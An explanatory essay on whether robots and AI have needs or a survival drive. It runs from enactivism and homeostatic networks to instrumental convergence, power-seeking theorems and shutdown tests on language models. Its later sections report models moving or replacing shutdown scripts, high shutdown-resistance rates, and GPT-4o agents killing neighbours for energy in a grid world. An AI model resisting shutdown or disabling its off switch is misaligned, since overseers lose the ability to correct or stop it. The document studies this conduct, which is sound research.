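If a robot preferred a dock that supplied real current to one that only raised its gauge, it would be pursuing energy rather than a reading. It might still not need energy in the way an animal does. A car needs petrol only because its owner can't drive it without any, and an empty tank doesn't harm the car. A plant needs water in a stronger sense, because drought is bad for the plant itself. Few people think plants feel thirst, whereas a dog needs water in this stronger sense and also feels thirsty.

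People who say a machine needs energy may be making any of three claims. The first is that it behaves as if it needs energy, for example by searching harder for a charger as its battery drains. The second is that it has needs, so running out of power would be bad for the machine itself and not only for its users. The third is that it feels those needs. Experiments on recharging and foraging measure behaviour, so they directly test only the first claim.

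### The argument from self-producing bodies

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that living things have needs because they have a metabolism. An animal constantly breaks down its own tissue and replaces it with material from food, so it survives only while this exchange continues. A machine with feedback controls still exists when it isn't running.

Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, makes a similar argument about AI in a 2026 article for The Conversation, which the news sites Digi24 (Romania) and Dnes.bg (Bulgaria) also covered. He compares a robot vacuum, a rabbit and a language model. The vacuum returns to its charger because its designers built it to. The rabbit protects itself by running from a fox, but even when there is no fox, its body is digesting food, repairing tissue and fighting infection. These processes replace the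 parts of the body that carry them out. For example, the gut lining absorbs food, and the body uses that food to rebuild the lining every few days. In Marshall's view, staying alive is the continuation of this activity rather than a result of it.

In safety tests, some language models have kept running by moving, renaming or replacing a shutdown script. Marshall argues that this differs from an organism staying alive, because the models' activity doesn't produce or replace the computers they run on, and interfering with the script only let them carry on with a task. He also distinguishes being switched off from dying, because death irreversibly ends the activity that sustains an organism. He treats it as a separate question whether AI could ever develop a self-maintaining organisation like that of living things, and accepts that resistance to shutdown could be dangerous even without a drive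 to survive.

Marshall also doubts that evolution can settle the matter. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has called survival the most fundamental goal of any agent and pointed out that evolution pushes organisms towards it. Marshall replies that natural selection makes useful traits more common over generations but doesn't instruct any individual rabbit to stay alive. Even if AI systems evolved in a similar way, we couldn't tell from that alone what continuing to run means for one of them. If he is right, an evolved reward would give a robot a motive with a history like that of a rabbit's hunger, but not a rabbit's needs.

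Theoretical biologists call the self-production of living things *autopoiesis*. *Enactivism*, a school of thought in cognitive science, holds that minds grow out of this kind of self-maintenance. Ezequiel Di Paolo applied the argument to robotics in a 2003 paper on robots inspired by organisms, and Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned it into two requirements for artificial agents. They argued that giving an AI a body is not enough if a designer still decides from outside what counts as good for the robot. The agent's own activity must produce and sustain it as a distinct system, and the agent must adjust how it interacts with its surroundings when its survival is at risk. A robot with a drive-reduction reward partly meets the second requirement, but it does nothing to produce itself.

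The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A thing has needs of its own only if its existence depends on its own continuing activity.
2. An animal's existence does, because its activity builds and replaces the parts of its body.
3. A robot's existence does not, because other people made its parts, and the parts stay intact when its battery runs flat. Someone can recharge the robot and switch it on again unchanged.
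4. So an animal meets a condition for having needs that a robot of this kind fails to meet, however reliably the robot recharges.

These steps are all consistent with a robot behaving as if it needs energy, so better foraging scores can't refute the argument. An opponent has to dispute one of the premises.

Dormant animals complicate the argument that a robot doesn't need energy as an animal does because it can be switched on again. A tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out until its metabolism all but stops and then revive when it gets wet, sometimes years later. It survives a halt in its activity much as a robot survives a flat battery. A defender of the argument can answer that the tardigrade built the body that survived the drying, whereas the robot didn't build its own. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the difference depend on who made the parts, so the fact that a robot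 can be switched on again proves much less than it seemed to.

*Living systems*, a philosophical critique of enactivism, rejects the inference from self-maintenance to purposes. Autopoietic theory and enactivism both start from the observation that organisms and their environments continually affect each other, but enactivists also describe organisms as having purposes. The critique argues that facts about these interactions don't justify that description, and that the original autopoietic theory didn't use it.

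Like an organism, a candle flame depends on its own continuing activity, because it melts the wax that feeds it. But nobody thinks that running out of wax is bad for the flame. An enactivist can reply that a flame doesn't build parts or adapt to threats as an organism does. That is true, but the enactivist must still explain why those abilities would create needs when melting wax to keep burning does not.

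### A network that regulates its own learning

In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio responded to the difference between organisms and machines by proposing machines with vulnerable bodies, whose condition would affect how the machines process information. A process resembling homeostasis might then provide something like feelings, which the machine could use to evaluate its behaviour and adapt to change.

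According to Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, earlier systems typically kept an arbitrary number within a range because a designer had labelled it "homeostatic". They wanted a regulated quantity that affected how well the system itself worked. Mini, the social robot whose hunger was only a number in a program, is an example of what they wanted to avoid.

They chose the *learning rate* of a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits. The learning rate sets how much a network changes its connections after each example. If it is too low, the network adapts slowly when the task changes, and if it is too high, each new example overwrites too much of what the network has already learned.

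Each digit acted on the network rather like food or poison. The network's learning rate started at 0.005. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the rate by 0.0005, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raised it by the same amount. The network could also reject a digit and keep its current rate.

Suppose the network makes this choice after every 100 images and the current image looks like a 7. The program trains one simulated copy of the network on the last 100 images at the current rate of 0.005 and another at 0.0055. It then checks how many of those images each copy classifies correctly. If the copy with the higher rate gets 62 right and the other gets 58, the network ingests the 7. If the higher rate doesn't improve the score, the network rejects the 7.

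The researchers made the task harder by repeatedly swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits. After a swap of 0 and 9, the correct answer for a picture of a 0 was "nine", and the same picture now raised the learning rate instead of lowering it. They compared the self-regulating network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and another whose rate changed at random. They ran each version 20 times.

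With no swaps, the constant rate worked best, and the self-regulating network was only slightly less accurate. The same was true with up to about 10 swaps in each pass through the training images. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The randomly changing rate gave erratic results. The researchers found the same pattern with a second set of images, of clothing.

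They also alternated between calm periods and periods of frequent swaps. The self-regulating network had the best average accuracy but did relatively badly in later calm periods. This may be because it quickly raised its learning rate when swaps became frequent but rarely lowered it again afterwards. An animal's body, by contrast, normally lowers its temperature again after a fever.

The experiment shows that a network can benefit from regulating its own learning rate, but it provides weaker evidence that vulnerability helped. Man and colleagues argue that the network has a stake in accurate recognition because, if it misreads a digit, it may wrongly predict the digit's effect on itself. But in their published pseudocode, the network's guess determines the actual effect as well as the predicted one. If it mistakes a 3 for an 8 and ingests it, its learning rate goes up, just as it predicted.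 The mistake changes which option the network considers but doesn't expose it to unexpected harm.

Comparing the self-regulating network with one that ingests nothing would help settle this. The second network would try a slightly higher and a slightly lower learning rate every 100 images and keep whichever worked best. If the second network did as well, the advantage would come from tuning the learning rate, not from depending on the digits. Man and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and they acknowledge that they didn't test their method against Adam, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the size of a network's learning steps.

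Even if vulnerability did help, the network would not meet Froese and Ziemke's requirements. A learning rate of zero would stop it learning but wouldn't destroy anything, and the network does nothing to produce the computer it runs on. The objection about designed rewards applies here too, because Man and colleagues wrote the rule that compares the two copies' accuracy, although they say the network's aim is to keep playing the game rather than to maximise an arbitrary reward. Even Horibe and Yoshida, who favour homeostasis as an open-ended objective for what they call mortal agents, describe it as an extrinsic motivation.

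### Identifying a drive by what it does

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind identify a mental state by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of. On this view, hunger is whatever state arises from a lack of food, makes an animal look for food and fades once the animal has eaten. If a low battery produces a state that plays the same role in a robot, then the robot has a drive, just as a manufactured heart pumps blood.

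Candia-Rivera similarly defines machine *interoception*, the sensing of the body's internal condition, by what a signal does rather than where it physically comes from. A battery reading that a robot merely displays doesn't count unless the robot also compares it with the limits of safe operation and uses it to choose actions. For example, a low reading might make the robot explore less to save power, or explore more to find a new charger.

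He lists four requirements that researchers can measure. The agent must keep accurate estimates of its internal state and hold that state within bounds when something disturbs it. It must also respond to its own uncertainty and change its subgoals as its internal state changes. A robot vacuum with a docking rule would meet at most the first two.

However, Candia-Rivera doesn't draw the functionalist's conclusion. He says his criteria are for empirical use and don't settle what such systems are, and he denies that artificial systems have any existential concern. So someone can define self-regulation by its function and still hold that a self-regulating machine has no needs.

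The functionalist reply is more convincing about drives than about needs. A robot whose battery setpoint is too low to keep it running has a drive to drain its battery. If its drive determined its needs, it would need an almost empty battery. It seems better to say that its drive leads it away from what it needs, as an addiction can in a person. A functionalist could instead say that the robot needs whatever keeps it working, but the car needs petrol in the same sense, so the functionalist must give a further reason to think that working is good for the robot itself.

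Some researchers look for that reason in how behaviour is organised rather than in metabolism. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (2003) defines adaptive behaviour as keeping essential variables within viable limits by adjusting one's interactions with the environment, and treats this as a level of organisation separate from the processes that build the body. Barandiaran and Rama suggest in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that an agent's skills and goals depend on one another, and that an error occurs when they stop fitting together.

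Barandiaran and Rama's example is a well-known mistake infants make. After repeatedly finding a toy in one place, a baby may watch someone hide it in a second place and still reach for the first. They explain this as a conflict among the baby's own goals and habits of movement, so the baby fails by its own standard rather than one set by evolution or an observer. If they are right, a robot with a similar organisation might also be able to fail by its own standards.

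Di Paolo had explored a similar possibility with simulated robots that steered towards light. He gave each artificial neuron a normal range of activity, and it changed its connections when it left that range. When he inverted the robots' vision, they at first steered the wrong way, but their connections kept changing until the robots approached the light again. He suggested that robots like these might preserve a habit in something like the way an organism preserves its life. Man and colleagues class such work with systems whose designers chose what to regulate, and object that the robots were not vulnerable to the consequences of their own activity.

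### A robot that loses its memory

Suppose a robot stores its map, value estimates and policy only in memory that is erased when it loses power. If the battery runs flat, someone can recharge the robot, but it will have lost everything it learned.

Losing its memory in a power failure wouldn't necessarily change how the robot behaves. A drive-reduction reward depends on the battery's charge, not the type of memory, so the robot would act exactly like one with permanent memory until the first power failure. It couldn't learn from that failure, because the failure would erase whatever it had learned. A robot that plans ahead might behave differently. If it expected a future reward of 14 with its training and only 9 without it, and its model included the memory loss, it would count a power failure as a loss of 5 and keep more charge in reserve.

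The loss does weaken the argument from self-producing bodies, because nobody can switch the robot back on unchanged. In the most common kind of computer memory, the electrical charges that store data leak away within a fraction of a second, so a circuit has to keep rewriting them. What the robot has learned therefore lasts only while the circuit keeps rewriting the data, which is closer to metabolism than anything a docking rule does. But the circuit doesn't rebuild itself or the memory chips, and both survive the power failure.

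A defender of the argument therefore has to choose whether needs come from the risk of irreversible loss or from self-production. This robot may need energy on the first view, but it has no such need on the second, where its fragile memory makes no difference. Froese and Ziemke's requirements point to the second view.

A small change to the case also raises a problem for functionalists. Suppose an engineer begins copying the robot's memory every night without the robot detecting it. The robot's internal workings and its drive to recharge stay the same, but a flat battery now destroys at most a day's learning. If the robot needed to protect its memory, that need is now much less pressing. A functionalist can explain the drive entirely by what happens inside the robot, but has to take the external backups into account to explain how much the robot stands to lose.

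### Feeling the need

A robot could permanently lose its memory without feeling anything. Man and colleagues regard feelings, in organisms that have minds, as the mental expression of how well the body is doing. Their network regulated a quantity that affected how well it worked. They measured the network's accuracy but didn't test whether it felt anything.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that complex computation alone can't give rise to consciousness. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) presents Seth's prize-winning essay on the subject as a challenge to the idea of conscious AI. If Seth is right, a robot could have an excellent model of its battery and a strong drive to charge it without feeling hungry.

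Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, imagines an AI that begs not to be switched off. There aren't enough resources to both keep it running and save a premature baby, who can't plead. Ciaunica would unplug the AI. On her view, which she calls Biological Idealism, conscious experience is fundamental and self-producing life is its necessary physical sign, so an AI can only imitate a being that feels. A functionalist would reject the premise that experience requires life, and an experiment on recharging couldn't settle this, because both sides can accept the same results. But they could agree that pleading is poor evidence of feeling in an AI trained to imitate people, and that the baby's silence isn't evidence that it feels nothing.

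## Why might an agent protect itself when its reward never mentions energy?

An AI could resist being switched off because it can't finish its task once it is off, even if it feels nothing and gets no reward for staying charged. Staying in operation because another goal requires it is called *instrumental self-preservation*. The can-collecting robot has a simple form of it, since recharging brings no reward but lets it collect more cans.

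Researchers have also designed agents that have neither an energy reward nor an ordinary task. One kind earns reward when its observations are predictable, and another chooses actions that preserve its future choices. These agents can learn or plan to avoid their own destruction.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract this. He called such tendencies *drives*, but unlike Hull's drives, they don't require the machine to be in a state of need.

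In a 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it gives a very low value to any action that lets someone turn it off. He predicted that, without careful design, it would also copy itself to other machines and steal resources.

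Omohundro allowed that a system might start out with inconsistent goals. It might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and waste its energy travelling in circles. He argued that a system able to improve itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and would act more and more like one with a single measure of success. By 2016, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, he had shortened the argument enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain it to friends.

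The argument doesn't apply to an ordinary chess program, because it searches only through legal moves and doesn't consider the possibility of being unplugged. To protect itself for the sake of chess, a system has to predict that being turned off will end its games, and it needs an action that could prevent the shutdown.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a similar example about a robot that fetches coffee in a 2019 online discussion, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A person may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best policy is to press the button, however unlikely the person is to interfere.

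Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person switches the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button first, assuming that pressing the button takes no time and carries no penalty. If pressing the button delays the coffee by one step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the expected reward for pressing falls to 0.9, so the robot should press only when the chance of being switched off is above 10 per cent.

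Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, still uses this kind of argument. He had said of chatbots, "They want to survive like we do." When the reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it needs to survive. His answer gives a reason to expect self-preserving behaviour, but it doesn't support the comparison with people, who usually want to go on living even when they have no task to finish.

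### Where Russell and LeCun disagree

The 2019 discussion began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They argued that intelligence helps an agent pursue a goal but doesn't supply the goal. In their view, animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and AI systems had no need to develop one because they did not evolve this way.

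Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, objected to the last step, arguing that even if evolution produces survival instincts, it may not be the only thing that can. But he thought the article was right to ask why the goals people choose for AI would favour seeking power.

Russell stressed that his robot had no built-in wish to survive, only the goal of fetching coffee. LeCun accepted that a robot might protect itself as a subgoal, but replied that this would last only until it had delivered the coffee, after which anyone could turn it off. So they agreed that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without a survival instinct, but disagreed about how likely people are to build a powerful machine whose goal gives it that reason and then fail to correct the goal in time.

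LeCun thought that designers would add safeguards to the goal, just as car makers fit brakes, and would change it when problems appeared. Russell replied that companies already give machines the wrong goals. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which he took as evidence that people can correct a bad goal. Russell saw the same case as evidence that people had deployed a bad goal in a system used by billions.

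A safeguard can also be too narrow. If designers subtract 5 from the coffee robot's reward for switching off the person, the robot will leave the button alone, but it may lock the kitchen door instead. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such exceptions to write into a goal one by one. Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan, since they might retaliate, and suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

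Russell proposed that we stop giving machines fixed goals that they treat as certain. Suppose the coffee robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the person wants coffee, which would make fetching it worth 1, and a 40 per cent chance that the coffee would do harm, worth −1. If the robot blocks the off switch and fetches the coffee, the expected value is 0.2. If it leaves the switch alone, and the person uses it only when the coffee would do harm, the expected value is 0.6. The robot therefore has a reason to let the person decide, but that reason disappears if the robot becomes certain about the coffee or thinks the person often makes mistakes.

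LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than built-in goals. In Russell's example, though, the strength of the subgoal depends on how much reward the robot would lose by being switched off. A robot that expects to deliver thousands of cups would lose much more than one with a single cup left to deliver.

LeCun also objected that AI systems of the time were not autonomous, because people trained them in advance and the systems then carried out their task without using any goal. That objection is weaker now that companies deploy language-model agents that plan as they work.

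Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, thought the disagreement was about whether people can give machines the right goals and how much risk of failure is acceptable. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not be. Turner later wrote that the two sides should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or the one the agent learns, given a particular environment and what we know about the agent's goal.

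### Counting the rewards that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used a mathematical theorem to address why an agent might protect itself. Suppose, for example, that an agent can choose one of ten states, including "off", and must stay there forever. A computer draws a reward for each state independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent goes to the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so the agent chooses "off" for one reward function in ten and avoids it for the other nine, although no reward was designed to favour staying on.

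The theorem doesn't require random rewards. It starts from any reward function and considers all the ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states. If the ten rewards are all different, the highest one falls on "off" in exactly a tenth of the rearrangements. The general result compares a larger group of long-run outcomes with a smaller one, and it has four conditions:

1. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent follows an optimal policy.
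2. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless run, so rewards along the way to its final state don't matter.
3. Swapping pairs of states can turn every outcome in the smaller group into an outcome in the larger one. In the example, one can swap "off" with any of the other nine states.
4. Outcomes in the two groups share no states with any other outcome that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

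Under these conditions, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger group as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so it tends to fall in the smaller group. In Turner and colleagues' example from the video game Pac-Man, turning left takes the player into a ghost and ends the game, while other directions leave thousands of outcomes reachable. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, the best policy is not to turn left, even though most of those rewards look nothing like the usual score.

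The second condition matters because a short-sighted agent may ignore its later options. Suppose the agent first chooses between switching itself off and entering a corridor that leads to the nine other states. With a discount factor of 0, it compares only the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor, so it prefers "off" for half of all reward functions. Turner and colleagues also prove a version that holds for every discount factor, but it requires a closer match between the two sets of options, which is harder to find in practice.

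The one-in-ten figure also depends on treating "off" like any other state. In Martin and colleagues' analysis of AIXI, death is always worth zero. If "off" is worth zero here and each of the other nine rewards is equally likely to be positive or negative, the agent chooses "off" only when all nine are negative, which happens for one reward function in 512.

### From possible rewards to trained agents

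Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and that some rearrangements of a reward's values are more likely to occur than others. They also say that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a dissertation that includes the theorem, extends the theory to learned policies.

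Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the rearrangements tell us little about how any particular agent will behave. If an agent values "off" at 3 and no other state above 2, it will switch itself off. Most rearrangements of those values would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. A defender might reply that slightly different training could easily have produced one of the rearrangements. But for the coffee robot, a rearrangement might move the reward from coffee to standing beside the fridge, and it isn't obvious why a small change in training would do that.

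Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose engineers replace "off" with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland contains 81 states and nine remain outside it, an agent with independently drawn rewards will prefer Dreamland nine times out of ten. If that prediction is right, engineers can easily make agents harmless. But a sensible agent might see all the dream states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour, including towards "off".

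Even if staying on would help an agent achieve its goal, it may not try to stay on. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A coffee robot might leave its off switch alone because it also gives weight to what the person wants. To support this, Thorstad cites asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, which it refused to do on moral grounds. But what a model says in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do. Tests that give language models a chance to block a shutdown measure their behaviour more directly.

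The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has also found that very intelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But Thorstad reports that Gallow distinguishes keeping an option open from maximizing the chance that it stays open. An agent that avoids destroying itself may therefore not try to guard against every remote threat. Gallow adds that taking power away from people could close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet understand when this would happen.

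These criticisms make the theorem a less reliable forecast of how trained systems will behave, but Russell's example doesn't depend on the theorem. A planning agent has a reason to stay on if it can achieve its goal only while running and nothing else in that goal favours letting itself be switched off. Finding out whether a particular system is like this requires examining what its training produced.

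### Rewarding predictability

Glen Berseth and his colleagues rewarded agents for keeping their observations familiar, using a method called SMiRL (surprise-minimising reinforcement learning). The agent maintains an estimate of how often it encounters each state, and it earns a higher reward when a new state is more probable under this estimate (Berseth, 2020, *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*). It then updates the estimate to include the new state.

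Suppose a simulated walker has been upright for eight steps and on the ground for two. If its reward for being in a state is the fraction of past steps it spent in that state, being upright brings a reward of 0.8 and lying down brings 0.2. The walker learns to allow for later changes in these fractions, so it may accept an unfamiliar state now if this makes future states more predictable.

In Tetris, falling pieces soon build up into a pile of new shapes if the player doesn't clear rows. The agent learned to clear rows because this kept the board looking the same. After 2,000 rounds of training, it played almost perfectly, without losing, and did about as well as an agent trained on the real score. In a version of the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs.

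Berseth and his colleagues also tested a simulated two-legged body. At the edge of a cliff, it learned to brace itself against the ground, which made falls much less likely. On a treadmill, it learned to jump forward so that it stayed on longer.

For comparison, other agents received a reward for novelty. In Tetris, they built increasingly varied patterns instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell. On the cliff, they jumped off, and on the treadmill, they rolled around and fell in many different ways. But seeking novelty can also favor survival. Turner and colleagues cite work on Atari games in which avoiding death helps a curious agent, presumably because it sees more of the game by staying alive. On the treadmill, combining the novelty and predictability rewards improved results. The novelty reward there depended on how well the agent could predict the next state, while the predictability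 reward depended on how familiar the state was.

The comparison is good evidence that a reward can produce self-preserving behaviour even if it doesn't include health or energy. The environments helped, because in each of them doing nothing led to failure, and failure led to unfamiliar observations. In a dark, quiet room, an agent could earn the same reward by sitting still until its battery ran out. Being on the ground can also become familiar after a fall. If the walker lies still for another 30 steps, it will have been on the ground for 32 of 40 steps, and lying down will earn a reward of 0.8.

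*SMiRL* (2019) reports that an agent's behaviour depends strongly on which observations its designer includes. A robot that receives only camera images would not find a falling battery surprising until it affected what the camera showed. Adding the battery reading would help, but a battery that stayed at 5 per cent would be just as predictable as one that stayed at 80. The paper also says that reducing surprise over long periods is still difficult, which could matter for a battery that takes hours to drain.

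### Keeping options open without a reward

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes an agent with a simulated physiology that can enter a state it can never leave, such as death from an unmet need. The agent receives no reward. It uses a model to predict where and when each policy would end, and what condition its body would be in. It then chooses the sequence of policies that most increases its *empowerment*, a measure of how much its choices can affect what happens next.

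Empowerment can be measured in bits. If a robot can reliably reach any of four rooms on its remaining charge, it has 2 bits of empowerment over where it ends up, because 2² = 4. If a full battery would let it reach 16 rooms, it would have 4 bits, so charging would gain it 2 bits. With a flat battery, it can bring about only one outcome and has 0 bits. The robot therefore has a reason to charge, even though no one told it that charge is good. It can also use its model to predict the danger before its battery runs low.

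In Turner and colleagues' theorem, options matter because the agent will want to use one of them. Ringstrom's agent seeks options for their own sake, so its self-preservation doesn't serve a separate task. He calls the change in empowerment *valence* and presents the agent as proof that a self-preserving system can work without a reward signal. A critic could reply that valence works much like a reward, since the agent picks the policy with the highest number. The designer still decided that the agent should increase its empowerment, and built the body in which some states are fatal.

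### Which threats, and for how long?

An energy reward differs from the other sources of self-preservation in what a designer has to specify, which threats the agent is likely to protect itself against, and whether it is likely to keep doing so after the task ends.

| Source of self-preservation | What the designer specifies | Threats it should cover | When the task is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
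| Energy reward | Setpoint and drive formula | Those that change the energy level | Continues |
| Task that requires the agent to be on | The task, and a way to learn or predict what would stop it | Any foreseeable threat to the task | Ends, unless more tasks will follow |
| Reward for predictability | Which observations count, and how to estimate their probability | Those that bring unfamiliar observations | Continues while the surroundings are unstable |
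| Seeking empowerment | A model of the body and its surroundings, and the outcomes that count as different | Those that the model predicts will reduce options | Continues |

The coffee robot, unlike a robot that regulates only its battery, has a reason to avoid water on the floor if it predicts the water would stop it from reaching the kitchen. But it would accept damage that didn't affect the coffee, such as a worn part that will fail next week.

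LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is right for a robot with a single errand, because once the cup arrives, being on and being off are worth the same. But a robot that expects to fetch a cup every morning still has a reason to stay on. If today's cup is worth 1 and each later cup is worth 90 per cent as much as the one before, the future cups are worth 9 in total. Doubt can also give a robot a reason to stay on. If it thinks there is a 2 per cent chance it brought the wrong cup, it could gain up to 0.02 by staying on to check, although a penalty of 0.03 for staying on would outweigh this.

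An experimenter could tell some of these motives apart by testing each robot after its task is finished. After the last cup, they would drain the battery to 20 per cent and leave a charger within reach. A robot with an energy reward should go to the charger, and so should one that seeks empowerment, if more charge would let it do more. The coffee robot would have no reason to move unless it expected another order.

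## Do shutdown tests on language models show a survival drive learned from reward?

A language model has no battery to recharge, and as far as published accounts show, no developer has rewarded one for staying on. Yet in several experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which some commentators have called a survival instinct.

A language model is a neural network that developers first *pretrain* to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to reward responses that a grader scores highly or that complete a task, such as fixing a computer program. If a model resists being switched off, the cause could lie in any of these stages or in the experimenters' instructions.

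Switching off a language model usually ends only one running session. Its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, remain in storage, so the company can start the model again.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems. A model ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which generally meant interfering with the shutdown.

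OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption.

When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent when the message explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2 per cent when the message said that the instruction to allow shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

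Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. The figures probably come from different versions of the test. Palisade tried the instruction both in the user's message and in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. If this difference in placement explains the gap, Grok 4's behaviour depended heavily on where the instruction appeared.

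A Google DeepMind team ran a similar test in 2025 and eliminated the resistance. According to Thorstad, the team told three leading models that the shutdown took priority and that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. All three then complied every time, even when told that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. The threat of replacement is a harder test of a survival drive because the model faces a permanent loss, not just an interruption.

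The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the resistance that remained in Palisade's tests came from Grok 4, which the DeepMind team didn't test. For o3, which both groups tested, the rates of resistance were 2 per cent and 0. The DeepMind instructions were also more specific. An instruction merely to "allow" a shutdown might not make clear that the model should make the request that triggers it. The DeepMind team used a stricter measure of compliance, which would make resistance look more common, so the way of counting can't explain the difference.

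A model that obeys a clear instruction may still have some tendency to protect itself, just as a hungry person may leave food alone when asked to. The DeepMind results are therefore evidence only against a motive strong enough to override the instruction. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication of the DeepMind test, suggests that future tests keep the clear instruction but make the task more urgent or the shutdown look like a system fault.

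### Agents that die at zero energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested language models in a world much more like those of the homeostatic agents. Each model controlled an agent on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1, while an energy source supplied 50. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

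The instructions explained these rules, including that an agent would die if its energy ran out, but didn't give the agents a goal. The models weren't trained in this world or rewarded for surviving in it, so any preference for staying alive came from their earlier training or from how the instructions described the world.

When energy was plentiful, the agents foraged and reproduced. In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of runs.

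Killing the other agent could only delay death. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it took all the other agent's energy at the start. But it could see only a few squares around it, so it couldn't be sure there was no food elsewhere.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50 to 0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50. They suggest that GPT-4o's original attacks may therefore have reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than game-playing. The result fits at least as well with the models acting out whatever scene the prompt describes, since they would then be expected to change their behaviour when the description changed. A lasting motive to stay alive in that world should have persisted, because the added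 sentence didn't make death any less likely.

The experiment was also small. Every published rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six runs per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five runs before the change and one after. If the change had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

Another experiment put an agent's survival in conflict with its task. Each model controlled an agent with instructions to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. On a safe route, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the route crossed poison that would soon kill the agent, each complied in only a third of runs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

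Those three models got only about half as far on the poisoned route as on the safe one, which suggests that their agents usually died before reaching the treasure. An agent that stopped at the edge may therefore have stopped because crossing the poison wouldn't have completed the task, rather than because it valued its life. A better test would let the agent reach the treasure before the poison killed it.

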